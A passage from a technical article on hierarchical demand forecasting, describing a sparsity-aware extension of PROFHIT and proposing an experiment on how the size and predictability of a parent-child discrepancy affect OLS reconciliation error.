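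*Large Scale Hierarchical Industrial Demand Time-Series Forecasting incorporating Sparsity* (2024) extends PROFHIT's penalty to products that sell rarely. It uses Poisson distributions for these products and normal distributions for series with more frequent sales. When a parent has both kinds of children, it approximates the Poisson distributions with normal ones before comparing the parent with the sum of its children.

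### An experiment nobody has run

None of these studies varies the size of the discrepancy and its predictability separately. Deleting more child series would make the discrepancy larger, but it would still be mostly predictable. The health datasets differ from the exact ones in subject, length and noise, as well as in whether they add up.

The theory makes a definite prediction that such an experiment could check. Suppose the base forecasts capture the whole predictable part of the discrepancy, *p*, and the gap also contains unrelated forecasting mistakes with a mean of zero and a variance of *v*. For a parent with *n* children, OLS reconciliation then changes the expected total squared error by

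$$
\frac{E[p^2]-v}{n+1}.
$$

The unpredictable part drops out completely. The table gives the predicted change for two children and *v* = 16.

| Mean squared discrepancy | None of it predictable | Half predictable | All predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −5.3 | −3.8 | −2.3 |
| 36 | −5.3 | +0.7 | +6.7 |
| 100 | −5.3 | +11.3 | +28.0 |

Researchers could test this with the Australian tourism data by adding a slowly changing amount and random noise to the parent series in different proportions. For each combination, they could compare the base forecasts with four alternatives: closing the whole gap between the parent forecast and the sum of the child forecasts, closing an estimated fraction of it, training with a soft penalty, and forecasting the discrepancy as another child. Forecasting the discrepancy should be the most accurate when it is large and predictable, but neither Kamarthi and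 colleagues nor Cristian and colleagues included this method.

A test with real discrepancies would need the parent and child figures as agencies first published them. Later revisions often remove part of the discrepancy, so a backtest on revised data would make the series look closer to additive than they were when forecasters were deciding whether to impose additivity.
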